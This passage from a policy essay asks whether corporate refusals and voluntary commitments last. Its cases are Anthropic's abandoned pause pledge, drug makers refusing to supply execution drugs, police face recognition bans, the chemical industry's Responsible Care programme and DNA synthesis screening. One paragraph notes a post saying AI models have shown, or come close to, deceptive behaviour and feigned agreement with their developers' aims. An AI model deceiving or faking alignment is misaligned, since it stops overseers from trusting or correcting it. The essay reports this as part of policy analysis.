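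Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and that AI capabilities would become cheaper and attract more developers. He recommended competitor clauses for the same reason. In his timetable, companies would try out the tests and safeguards for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and legislators could then turn whatever had proved practical into law, perhaps within about two years. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge 17 months after he published this timetable.

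### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky led the work on the policy that dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account, he wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, and that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. His goals had been to make companies work harder on safeguards, to test practices that laws might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He still held these goals, but he no longer thought that a commitment to pause unilaterally helped achieve them.

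Karnofsky's main reason was what he calls the grey zone. Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that one of its models posed little risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Under a cautious pledge, the company would stop at the start of that period, but legislators might not be persuaded until its end. Karnofsky thought that a company pausing in the meantime would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit.

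This is a serious problem for the bridge argument. A pause in the grey zone could fail even if rivals gained nothing from it, because it would use up the company's credibility before the evidence arrived. But outside testing or a visible accident might shorten the gap between the two dates, and a pause might also be part of the evidence. Karnofsky himself thinks that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't trust anyone to specify them in advance.

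Some readers disputed that his position had been consistent, and one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cited both the Carnegie primer and the 2023 essay against him. The older texts support each side to some extent. They said that voluntary policies would be inadequate and that companies might need a way out, but they also presented delay as part of the commitment, and the 2023 essay looked forward to wide agreement that pausing would be right under certain conditions. By 2026 he thought that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and that it was better to admit this.

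*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related worry about triggers. It describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and development has continued. This broke no commitment, because nobody had made one like it. But if people get used to each warning sign as it appears, they may keep changing what would trigger a pause, and the law that was supposed to follow may never seem urgent.

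Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company unilaterally stop capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody follows. Resuming wouldn't break a promise, because the refusal would have a planned end. He also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others join, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about the strategic situation, which companies seldom do.

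The more modest parts of Karnofsky's plan have done better. He believes that Anthropic's policy made its models more resistant to attempts to extract weapons advice, because it gave many separate teams a public target. Laws in several places now draw on company safety frameworks, though Karnofsky observed in February 2026 that none had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. In his experience, legislators are much more willing to require what companies already do. If so, law should follow more readily from a refusal that companies are already keeping than from a threshold pledge whose condition nobody has met, since banning a product that nobody sells disrupts little.

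### How long the bridge has to stand

On this view, a refusal only has to last until a binding law is passed. Suppose a company abandons refusals at a constant rate *a* and legislators pass binding rules at a constant rate *b*, independently of each other. The chance that the law comes first is *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 10% a year and *b* is 20%, that chance is two in three. If five companies must all hold out, and each gives way at 10% a year, it falls to 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 29%.

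Refusing might also speed up the law. If it raises *b* from 20% to 30%, a single company's chance rises from 67% to 75%. But refusing could instead slow the law down, if legislators decide that the industry is already handling the problem. Karnofsky acknowledged this danger in 2023. He replied that if support for regulation were strong, legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum, and that otherwise industry standards with conditional pauses would be better than nothing. That reply is weaker now that the best-known conditional pause is gone.

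How long a refusal must last also depends on the kind of law that is meant to follow. Lifland's group thinks that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. A refusal that only has to last until an American statute passes can be much shorter. Amodei's November 2026 essay takes this domestic approach, setting out principles for legislation and then the steps Anthropic was already taking towards them.

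### Technologies that nobody built

Both views are more plausible if people have often left tempting technologies alone, and there is some evidence that they have. Matthijs Maas, in his Verfassungsblog essay, lists many cases besides the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes. Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". For centuries hardly anyone in England pursued mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, which suggests that a rule can have a large effect if everyone thinks it binds everyone else.

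The research group AI Impacts looked for cases in which a lot of money was at stake. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* covers three:

| Technology | What was at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to limit global warming | Benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, for $1–10 billion a year | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
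| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and thousands of lives | Bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that raised US construction costs about tenfold |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | Vaccines more than a month sooner | Ethical norms, enforced by review boards |

In these cases norms were strongest when regulation backed them. AI Impacts points out that regulators get blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something that goes well, so they have good reason to say no. A company selling the product has the opposite incentives. Restraint can also reinforce itself. When countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the plants remained expensive. But a norm that depends on a small group can collapse suddenly. After the editor of a major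 climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Very few of these cases, however, involve a company turning down a profit. Most of Maas's concern governments, which don't go bankrupt if they cancel a weapon. In the AI Impacts cases, the benefits were enormous but spread across the public, and no single firm could have collected most of them, which AI Impacts calls the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. A vaccine maker, for example, might have earned little extra by finishing two months earlier, however many lives that saved.

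I think the objection largely succeeds against using this history to show that a lone company will hold out. It is weaker against the argument that refusals can last long enough for law to follow, because the cases suggest that norms and rules, once they bind everyone, can hold back something valuable for decades. Even then, AI may be harder to restrain. Maas notes that restraint by one actor alone was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or absent in AI, which already earns money at every stage.

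### What would count as evidence

The two views lead to different expectations, and a case can support one while counting against the other.

| View | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals last when breaking them costs more than keeping them | Costly refusals survive where outsiders can see a breach and somebody other than the company can punish it. They end soon after the forgone profit grows or the penalty shrinks. | Costly refusals survive for years with no penalty for breaking them, or companies break their word despite a penalty larger than the gain. |
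| Refusals are a bridge to law | Binding rules on the same technology arrive while the refusal is still in force. | The refusal ends first, the law demands much less than the company had promised, or companies use the refusal to argue that no law is needed. |

The first view overlaps with the argument from competition, since a rival's success is one thing that increases what a company loses by refusing. The two differ when a rival takes the business and the company still refuses. If the company faced a large penalty for giving in, that penalty probably explains why it held firm. If it didn't, neither view accounts for the refusal well, and the managers' convictions become a better explanation.

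The same public alarm may produce both a refusal and a law, so timing alone can't show that the refusal helped bring about the law. The evidence for a link is stronger if the law copies the company's terms, or if legislators cite the refusal as proof that the industry can manage without the product. It also helps to know whether the company lobbied for the law. A company that has given up a product has a commercial reason to want its rivals banned from selling it, and one that opposes such a ban probably wants to be able to sell the product again.

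## The view that refusing is futile or wrong because others will build it anyway

A refusal can last for decades and achieve nothing if customers buy the same thing elsewhere. Some people conclude that companies shouldn't refuse at all. The argument from competition predicts that a company will eventually give way, whereas this argument holds that refusing does no good or makes things worse, however long it lasts.

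### The case against holding out

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who is out of work and opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches them. The colleague says that if George turns it down, the job will go to a chemist without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm. George's refusal would then probably speed up the work he objects to. Williams meant the example as an objection to judging acts only by their consequences, but companies often hear the colleague's argument that someone else will do the work anyway.

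The argument is stronger for a company than for George, because a careful supplier can do more than work slowly. It can test the product properly, turn away the worst customers and cut off a buyer who misuses it. Those safeguards are lost if it leaves the market to a supplier who has none of them. Brad Smith worried about this with face recognition even as Microsoft refused to sell it to the police.

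Another argument is that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, so managers shouldn't be able to veto a lawful policy. Critics said this about Apple when it refused to help the FBI unlock a phone in 2016, and American officials make a similar argument about companies that won't supply drugs for executions. The Justice Department's *Restoring and Strengthening the Federal Death Penalty* (2026) cites a count in which supporters of capital punishment won all 18 public votes on it since 1968. If legislators enact a punishment, juries impose it and courts uphold it, it seems odd that a drug company's board could stop it.

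But a company that declines to sell something isn't really vetoing it, because the government can still pass a law requiring the sale or make the product itself. The same Justice Department report suggested authorising federal agencies to produce pentobarbital, a sedative used in executions, according to Daily Press' *Justice Dept aims to ramp up executions* (2026). The democratic objection is much stronger against a company that disobeys a valid court order than against one that turns down a customer. The objection also assumes that only one electorate matters, but a multinational company answers to several governments, which may disagree.

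### Whether others step in, and whether that settles it

The argument makes a factual claim, that someone else will provide the product, and a moral one, that the company therefore shouldn't refuse. A person can accept either claim without the other.

The factual claim is a matter of degree. Let *s* be the share of the lost supply that others provide over some period, and *h* the harm done by each replacement unit, relative to the original. Refusing reduces total harm only if

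*s* × *h* < 1.

If others replace 80% of the supply and their version does 10% more harm per unit, refusing cuts the harm by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). If their version does 30% more harm per unit, refusing raises it by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Delay lowers *s*, the share of the supply that others replace. If rivals need two years to fill the gap completely, they replace only 80% of the supply over ten years. A delay is worth more than this if people use it to pass a law or prepare a defence.

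Even when *s* × *h* is exactly 1, the moral claim doesn't follow. A hired killer could truthfully say that the client would have found somebody else, and hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse. We usually hold people responsible for their own actions as well as for outcomes. But this reply is weaker when the replacement would do more harm. If George's replacement would cause thousands of extra deaths, it is hard to believe that George's staying out of the work matters more than preventing them.

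The prediction that others will step in can also be self-fulfilling. If each of 25 suppliers sells because it expects the other 24 to sell, they will all be right, but only because they reasoned the same way. The makers of execution drugs faced this situation, and all refused to sell.

### Drug makers and executions

In 2010, 34 of the 35 states that executed prisoners by lethal injection used the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, and Hospira was its only American maker, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). Production had stopped, and Hospira planned to restart it in Italy. The Italian authorities wanted Hospira to control the drug all the way to the final user so that no prison could use it for an execution. In a statement on 21 January 2011, reprinted by the Texas Death Penalty blog (2011), Hospira said it would leave the market instead.

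Hospira had never condoned the use of thiopental in executions, but it stopped selling the drug because of pressure from Italy. The company said it couldn't risk being held liable if prisons obtained the drug, according to Fierce Pharma's *Thiopental shortage to linger with Hospira's exit*. Its exit is therefore better evidence about government pressure than about corporate conscience. It also deprived hospitals of the drug, though they had done nothing wrong.

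Some states had found replacements before Hospira announced its decision. Oklahoma had used pentobarbital in an execution the month before. Fierce Pharma reported that Arizona had bought thiopental from a foreign supplier and that Nebraska had found a source in India. In December 2011 the European Union began to require authorisation for exports of both drugs, to prevent their use in executions. By 2013 states were turning to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order for individual patients. Two of these pharmacies asked Texas to return the drugs it had bought from them, and Texas refused, according to IPS's *Texas, Pharmacies Clash over Execution Drugs* (2013).

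Pfizer bought Hospira in 2015 and kept its refusal. On 13 May 2016 it extended that refusal, announcing that it would limit distribution of the drugs and monitor whether buyers complied (Pfizer, 2016). This was more precise than Hospira's exit because hospitals could still get the drugs. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reported that all 25 makers with federal approval for potential execution drugs had by then declared their opposition.

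A spokesman for Texas prisons expected Pfizer's ban to have no effect on executions, according to Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States*, which noted that Pfizer didn't make pentobarbital, by then the most common choice for single-drug executions. About a dozen states had also passed laws to hide where their drugs came from. Officials said these laws protected suppliers from harassment, but The Intercept's *Pfizer’s Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (2016) quoted a defence lawyer, Dale Baich, who said states had never offered proof of a manufacturer being harassed. The laws made it harder for a company to find out that a prison had its product. They also weaken the democratic argument, since voters can hardly supervise purchases that the state hides from them.

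Manufacturers that suspected a breach had little success in blocking executions. In April 2017 Fresenius and West-Ward went to court to stop Arkansas using drugs that their contracts barred distributors from selling for executions, according to Fortune's *These Two Drug Companies Want to Legally Block Executions in Arkansas* (2017). Arkansas still executed four people that month. According to Schulte's *Drugmakers object to use of products in Neb. execution*, Sandoz and Hikma asked Nebraska in 2018 to return any of their drugs for a refund. Fresenius sued, but Nebraska still carried out its first execution in nearly 21 years. The state then had trouble finding more drugs and had not executed anyone else by May 2026.

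#### What happened to the number of executions

The Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026) gives the number of executions for every year since 1976. The figures below are averages over five-year periods.

| Period | Executions a year | Compared with 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 46.0 | 100% |
| 2011–2015 | 37.6 | 82% |
| 2016–2020 | 21.4 | 47% |
| 2021–2025 | 25.0 | 54% |

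The drug makers' refusals probably explain only part of the drop, because executions were falling long before the companies refused. They fell from 98 in 1999 to 46 in 2010, or about 6.6% a year. If that decline had continued, there would have been about 321 executions from 2011 to 2020. There were 295, or 92% of that number. If executions had instead stayed at 46 a year, there would have been 460, and 295 is 64% of that. So states probably replaced between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the supply they lost. The estimate is rough, because courts, governors and the pandemic also stopped executions, and 1999 was a peak, which makes the earlier decline look steeper.

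The averages don't show how much states differ. South Carolina went 13 years without an execution, largely because it couldn't get drugs, and resumed in 2024 after passing a secrecy law. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018, and its governor has repeatedly postponed executions because of the supply problem. The federal government lost its supply of thiopental in 2011 and didn't announce a source of pentobarbital until 2019, after which it executed 13 people in about six months. A delay of several years could keep a prisoner alive long enough to have their sentence commuted.

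Since then, politics has mattered more than supply, and a state determined to execute people can evidently find a way to do so. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) reports 47 executions in 2025, the most since 2009, including 19 in Florida. Miller and Mesa's count in *Map of States With Most Executions as Death Row Pastor Depicts TX* (2026) implies another 39 in 2026 by 20 November. Florida carried out 20 of these, a state record, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida Conducts 20th Execution This Year* (2026).

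#### What the replacements were like

The replacements have been expensive. On 3 October 2026 Indiana had no drugs for an execution due on 5 November (Smith, 2026, *Indiana plans to proceed with execution after botched Tennessee attempt*). It received six vials of pentobarbital on 29 October, for $275,000. Defence lawyers said a hospital would have paid $9,000, about a thirtieth as much. From a badly redacted invoice, the lawyers identified the seller as a compounding pharmacy that was facing suspension of its licence after failed inspections (Rahman, 2026, *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe*). Officials wouldn't confirm this, but the execution went ahead on schedule.

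The replacements have probably also been worse, though this is harder to show. Ohio, Oklahoma and Arizona, which had turned to the sedative midazolam, botched executions in 2014. Tennessee halted executions for years, and a review found it had not tested its drugs properly, according to The Intercept (2025). Some states have carried out executions without drugs. The Justice Department says supply problems led states to bring back the firing squad, which five now allow, and Alabama and Louisiana have used nitrogen gas. One nitrogen execution in Alabama took nearly 40 minutes, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025).

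It is unclear whether a faulty drug caused the best-known failure. On 30 September 2026, Christa Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital in Tennessee. Her lawyers think the drug probably pooled in her arms and never reached her bloodstream, in which case a better supplier wouldn't have helped. *Why Tennessee’s Botched Death Row Execution Could Happen Anywhere* (Blakinger, 2026) quotes a legal expert who says such failures "happen all the time". The lawyers want to examine the drug, but Tennessee is trying to stop them because it says this would reveal the supplier (CBS News, *Tennessee moves to prevent Christa Pike's attorneys from examining drug*, 2026).

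The older method wasn't humane either. ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026) explains that it combined an anaesthetic with a paralytic, so if the anaesthetic failed, the prisoner might be in pain and unable to show it. Still, if refusals pushed states towards untested drugs and unreliable pharmacies, some prisoners probably suffered more because of them. That is the strongest evidence here for the view that refusing can be wrong. An opponent of the death penalty might reply that ugly executions turn the public against it. Miller and Mesa report that a Gallup poll taken after the Pike execution attempt found support for the death penalty at 49%, down from 52% a year earlier and the lowest since 1971. That is a small change, and it would be grim to rely on prisoners' suffering to win the argument.

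#### Why the drug makers haven't given in

The drug makers kept their bans even though other suppliers replaced them. The Intercept (2023) reported that the bans were still in force more than a decade after the first ones, and that Baxter had confirmed its ban covered medical equipment as well as drugs. When it emerged in 2025 that Texas had spent $775,000 on execution drugs, the campaign group Reprieve was still accusing states of violating the companies' controls. In 2026 the Justice Department was still planning for the possibility that it couldn't buy the drug it wanted.

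The most likely reason is that refusing costs the drug companies almost nothing. If all 47 executions in 2025 had used drugs at Indiana's price, the market would have been worth about $13 million. Pfizer paid more than a thousand times as much for Hospira. Supplying executions would also have created legal risks in Europe and upset the doctors who buy the companies' other products.

Some replacement suppliers have also given in to pressure. The two Texas pharmacies tried to back out in 2013, and a company reported to have supplied pentobarbital for the federal executions had stopped selling it by 2024. Even less scrupulous sellers can give in once they are identified, so there may not always be another one willing to sell.

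### Police face recognition

When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft restricted their face recognition in June 2020, American police lost little access to the technology. Microsoft wasn't selling it to them. Amazon had few known police customers, the most prominent being a sheriff's office in Oregon, and police in Orlando had already tried and dropped its software. Most departments that used face recognition bought it from specialists, including NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, neither of which joined the refusals.

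Clearview AI became the best-known alternative. By early 2020 it said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its service, which compares a photograph with billions of pictures collected from the web without their subjects' consent. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches. Clearview would probably have grown this much even if the larger companies had not withdrawn, since it had its customers before they did.

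As far as anyone can tell, Clearview's software was no less accurate than the Amazon product it replaced. Clearview did well in US government tests in 2021, and Amazon had not submitted its software for comparable testing. But Clearview was much less cautious about where its photographs came from. It is the kind of supplier Brad Smith worried about, though Microsoft's refusal did not create an opening for it. A more careful supplier would not have solved every problem either. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and the officers' decision to rely on the match did as much damage as the software's mistake.

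All three companies later had to explain what their refusals covered:

| Company | What it refused in 2020 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" face recognition | Won a British government contract in 2023, worth about £55 million, for a biometrics platform that includes face matching. It said this was not general purpose. |
| Amazon | Police use, for one year | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. In 2024 it emerged that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's image software, and Amazon said the ban on police face matching still applied. |
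| Microsoft | Sales to US police until a national law exists | Congress has passed no such law. In 2024 Microsoft also barred US police from using its hosted OpenAI models for face recognition. |

Microsoft's refusal has held up best, and the company extended it to cover a new product. IBM was known for having given up face recognition, but because of a qualifying phrase in its refusal, a government could still buy face matching from it for police and immigration officers. Amazon's position depends on a distinction between matching faces and analysing images in other ways, which outsiders would struggle to check. These statements are at least two years old, and any of the companies could have changed its practice since without saying so.

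### Axon and the body camera

Axon's refusal had more effect because Axon controlled the cameras and Motorola Solutions, the obvious replacement, also held back. A smaller maker, Wolfcom, was developing the feature in 2020 but could not have supplied most of the country. So a dominant company can delay a product without any agreement, provided its main rival doesn't see an opportunity to sell it instead.

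The refusal covered less than it might seem to, though. Police could take a still image from Axon's footage and run it through another company's software. By 2025 American immigration officers were also scanning people's faces in the street with a phone app. Neither method checks every passer-by automatically, as a camera can, and Axon's decision preserved that difference.

Axon itself began to close the gap with its trial in Edmonton. Rick Smith wrote that testing outside the United States would help the company prepare for later evaluations, including American ones. The futility argument doesn't explain this reversal well, since Axon had not lost its customers to a less careful rival. Legislators mostly did not use the intervening six years to write rules for face-matching cameras.

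### How much others replaced

The cases differ mainly in how easily the customer could get a substitute.

| Refused product | Share others replaced | How fast | Quality and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution drugs | Roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths, judged by executions from 2011 to 2020 | At once in some states, 13 years in South Carolina | Much dearer, often from suppliers with weaker controls, and in some cases a different method |
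| Police face recognition | Nearly all | Other suppliers were already selling it | Similar accuracy, with fewer scruples about where photographs came from |
| Live face matching on body cameras | Little for six years | Axon began its own trial in 2025 | Stills and phone apps did part of the job |

The earlier formula doesn't settle whether refusing to supply execution drugs worked. If states replaced 80% of the supply and each execution caused 25% more suffering, total suffering stayed the same while a fifth fewer people died. The refusals would then seem successful to someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths, but perhaps not to someone who cares mainly about pain.

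The five questions help to explain why the refusals lasted even where they achieved little.

| Question | Execution drugs | Police face recognition, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| What did refusing cost? | Almost nothing in execution sales, though Hospira also lost its medical sales of thiopental. | Little existing business and an unknown amount of future sales. |
| Were rivals bound? | European exporters were, by law. Approved makers had similar policies, but compounding pharmacies were free to sell. | No. Specialist suppliers carried on. |
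| Who could notice a breach? | Lawyers and reporters, unless secrecy laws hid the supplier. | Reporters and campaigners, mostly through public contracts. |
| What did a breach cost? | Possible liability in Europe and damage to a medical brand. | Criticism from staff and civil rights groups. |
| Who could change the promise? | Management, within the limits of export law. | Management. |

Neither group of companies gave up much, so their refusals are weak evidence of what a company would do if a less careful rival were taking a large and growing share of its main business. They do show that a company can keep refusing for more than a decade while others replace its product.

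## Do promises without penalties change what companies do?

The drug makers and face recognition companies kept refusals that cost them little. If keeping a promise is expensive and breaking it brings no penalty, managers can leave the promise in place and do less than it requires. Outsiders rarely have the data to catch this, but they do for the American chemical industry. Since 1987 its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government, whatever their owners have promised. Researchers have used these reports to compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that didn't.

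### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the American public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation, because an accident at a careless company would damage it too.

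The industry's main trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that its members ratified in October 1989. Every member had to take part. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices for goals such as preventing pollution and accidents. These promises covered how to run a plant rather than which products to refuse to make, but they depend on enforcement just as refusals do.

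The codes specified actions for companies to take but not results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it.

The programme had no penalties partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. The trade body's board also consisted of executives from the companies it would have had to punish. Its stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In terms of club theory, a member could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its requirements.

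### Members and non-members compared

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Adding up pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because some of the chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A plant's total was

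*E* = Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> × *e*<sub>c</sub>,

where *e*<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and *w*<sub>c</sub> is 1 divided by the size of spill that requires an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level. By this measure, a company improved if its plants became cleaner relative to similar plants.

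Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. The yearly shortfall in improvement was small, about 6% of the typical spread between companies. When King and Lenox looked at whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but so few companies joined or left that this test could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster than others.

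The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. But nearly all of the acceleration came from non-members, whose yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution, though not in the way its members had promised, and comparing members with non-members understates its effect.

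### Allowing for who joins

Companies choose whether to join these programmes, so simply comparing members with non-members is unreliable. A company that struggles to reduce pollution may join because it needs the good publicity, which would make it look as though membership caused its pollution. Companies that were going to clean up anyway may also join, which would make the programme look more effective than it is.

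Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by drawing on differences between plants owned by the same company, since a company that joins makes all its plants members. If Dow Chemical faces local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it has more reason to join, because it will have to clean up that plant anyway. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, though pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change what the Louisiana plant emits. For each plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the circumstances of the company's other plants to predict whether the company would join, then tested whether predicted membership went with higher or lower pollution at that plant. For companies with only one plant, they used other predictors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade body before the programme existed. The method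 assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another.

The data covered toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' plants polluted over 20% more by this measure than similar plants. After the correction, the gap fell to about 5% and was not statistically significant, so most of the original gap reflected which companies joined. The programme's plausible effect ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so any reduction was probably small.

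In several versions of the analysis that let the effect vary over time, members' plants raised their pollution intensity by 7–9% relative to others. The average plant was reducing its intensity by 6% a year, so joining would have cancelled out more than a year of progress. These estimates passed only a lenient test of significance, and those for some other periods did not pass it. When the two economists later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants, the average increase was about 15%. The estimates differ too much to show reliably how large the harm was. But neither version, nor the study by King and Lenox, found that the promise reduced members' pollution.

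It is unclear why promising to pollute less would lead to more pollution. Regulators may inspect members less often, or managers may treat membership as a substitute for spending on equipment. The results are consistent with both explanations but don't test either. The cleanest plants seem to have slipped the most, while some of the dirtiest improved a little, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members.

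### Why the same programme may have prevented accidents

Using similar methods, the same two economists found that membership in Responsible Care reduced serious accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69% (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*). When they instead matched members' plants with similar ones, they found a reduction of only 0.66.

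The larger figure depends heavily on the correction for which companies join. Members' plants had more accidents than others, about 1.6 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.1. If membership prevented 69% of accidents, members would otherwise have had about 4.3, nearly four times the rate at other plants. That is possible, since members ran larger and more hazardous plants, but the matching estimate, a reduction of a little under 30%, is easier to believe. That would still be a substantial effect for a programme without penalties.

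Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, explain the contrast between safety and pollution by what each promise cost companies. An explosion destroys a company's plant and exposes it to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Preventing accidents is often cheap, because safety improves when senior managers pay attention to it, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Responsible Care helped get managers' attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at regular meetings. Reducing pollution often required new equipment, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a company that cut its emissions might gain nothing in return.

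This explanation is plausible, and it makes the accident result less encouraging for refusals. The programme seems to have helped companies do something that was already in their interest. A company that refuses to sell a profitable product is more like the polluters, who had to give up money for other people's benefit.

The programme also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other chemical firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If the programme prevented accidents, some of this protection was deserved. But it also gave members much of what they wanted from the programme whether or not they reduced their pollution.

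### What outside certification changed

Critics of Responsible Care had long asked for independent checks. In 1996 the trade body introduced voluntary reviews by other companies, but these reviews did not look for violations or measure emissions. In 2002 it announced that every member would have to be certified by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, according to the draft study *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

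By then the programme required little beyond what the law did. Laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original programme in 1988 and 75% by 2002. This roughly fits the bridge argument, though Bhopal prompted both the programme and some of the new rules.

Certification seems to have made no difference to pollution. The final version of the study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years, which removes any trend that affected both groups, and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Comparing only the pounds of emissions cut can mislead. In a simple comparison in the 2013 draft, members cut far more pounds than non-members, but they had started with higher emissions, and the typical percentage decline was much the same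 in both groups.

The results for accidents were similar. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), also tested whether membership itself still reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, and found no significant reduction. This need not contradict the earlier result, which covered 1988 to 2001. The programme may have helped most in its first years, when memories of Bhopal were fresh, or other companies may have caught up.

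Certification may have achieved so little because of what the auditors checked. They confirmed that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals and could show some progress, but the programme set no limit on emissions, so a company could pass and still pollute more than its competitors. An audit also deters cheating only if companies that fail it face consequences.

Certification has a better record elsewhere. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others. American nuclear operators went further by setting up their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By the time King and Lenox wrote, the body had twice given its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox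 cite this body as a success but note that it had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the regulator could punish offenders. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders.

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers supply. Most customers are doing ordinary research, but a few sequences could help somebody make a dangerous virus. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both the customer and the sequence, and to refuse orders they can't justify. This promise is closer to a refusal than Responsible Care was, because keeping it means turning away sales.

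The consortium's best-known members include Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world market. Many smaller suppliers stayed out, which could save them the cost of screening. A determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so an 80% share is less reassuring here than it would be in a pollution programme, where the members' reductions would count whatever other companies did.

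When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 providers, 36 filled orders that screening should have stopped, according to results made public in 2024. Those companies may have kept their promise, because a company can check every order and still fail to recognise a dangerous one. As with the chemical codes, the companies promised to follow a procedure, which did not guarantee the result the public cared about.

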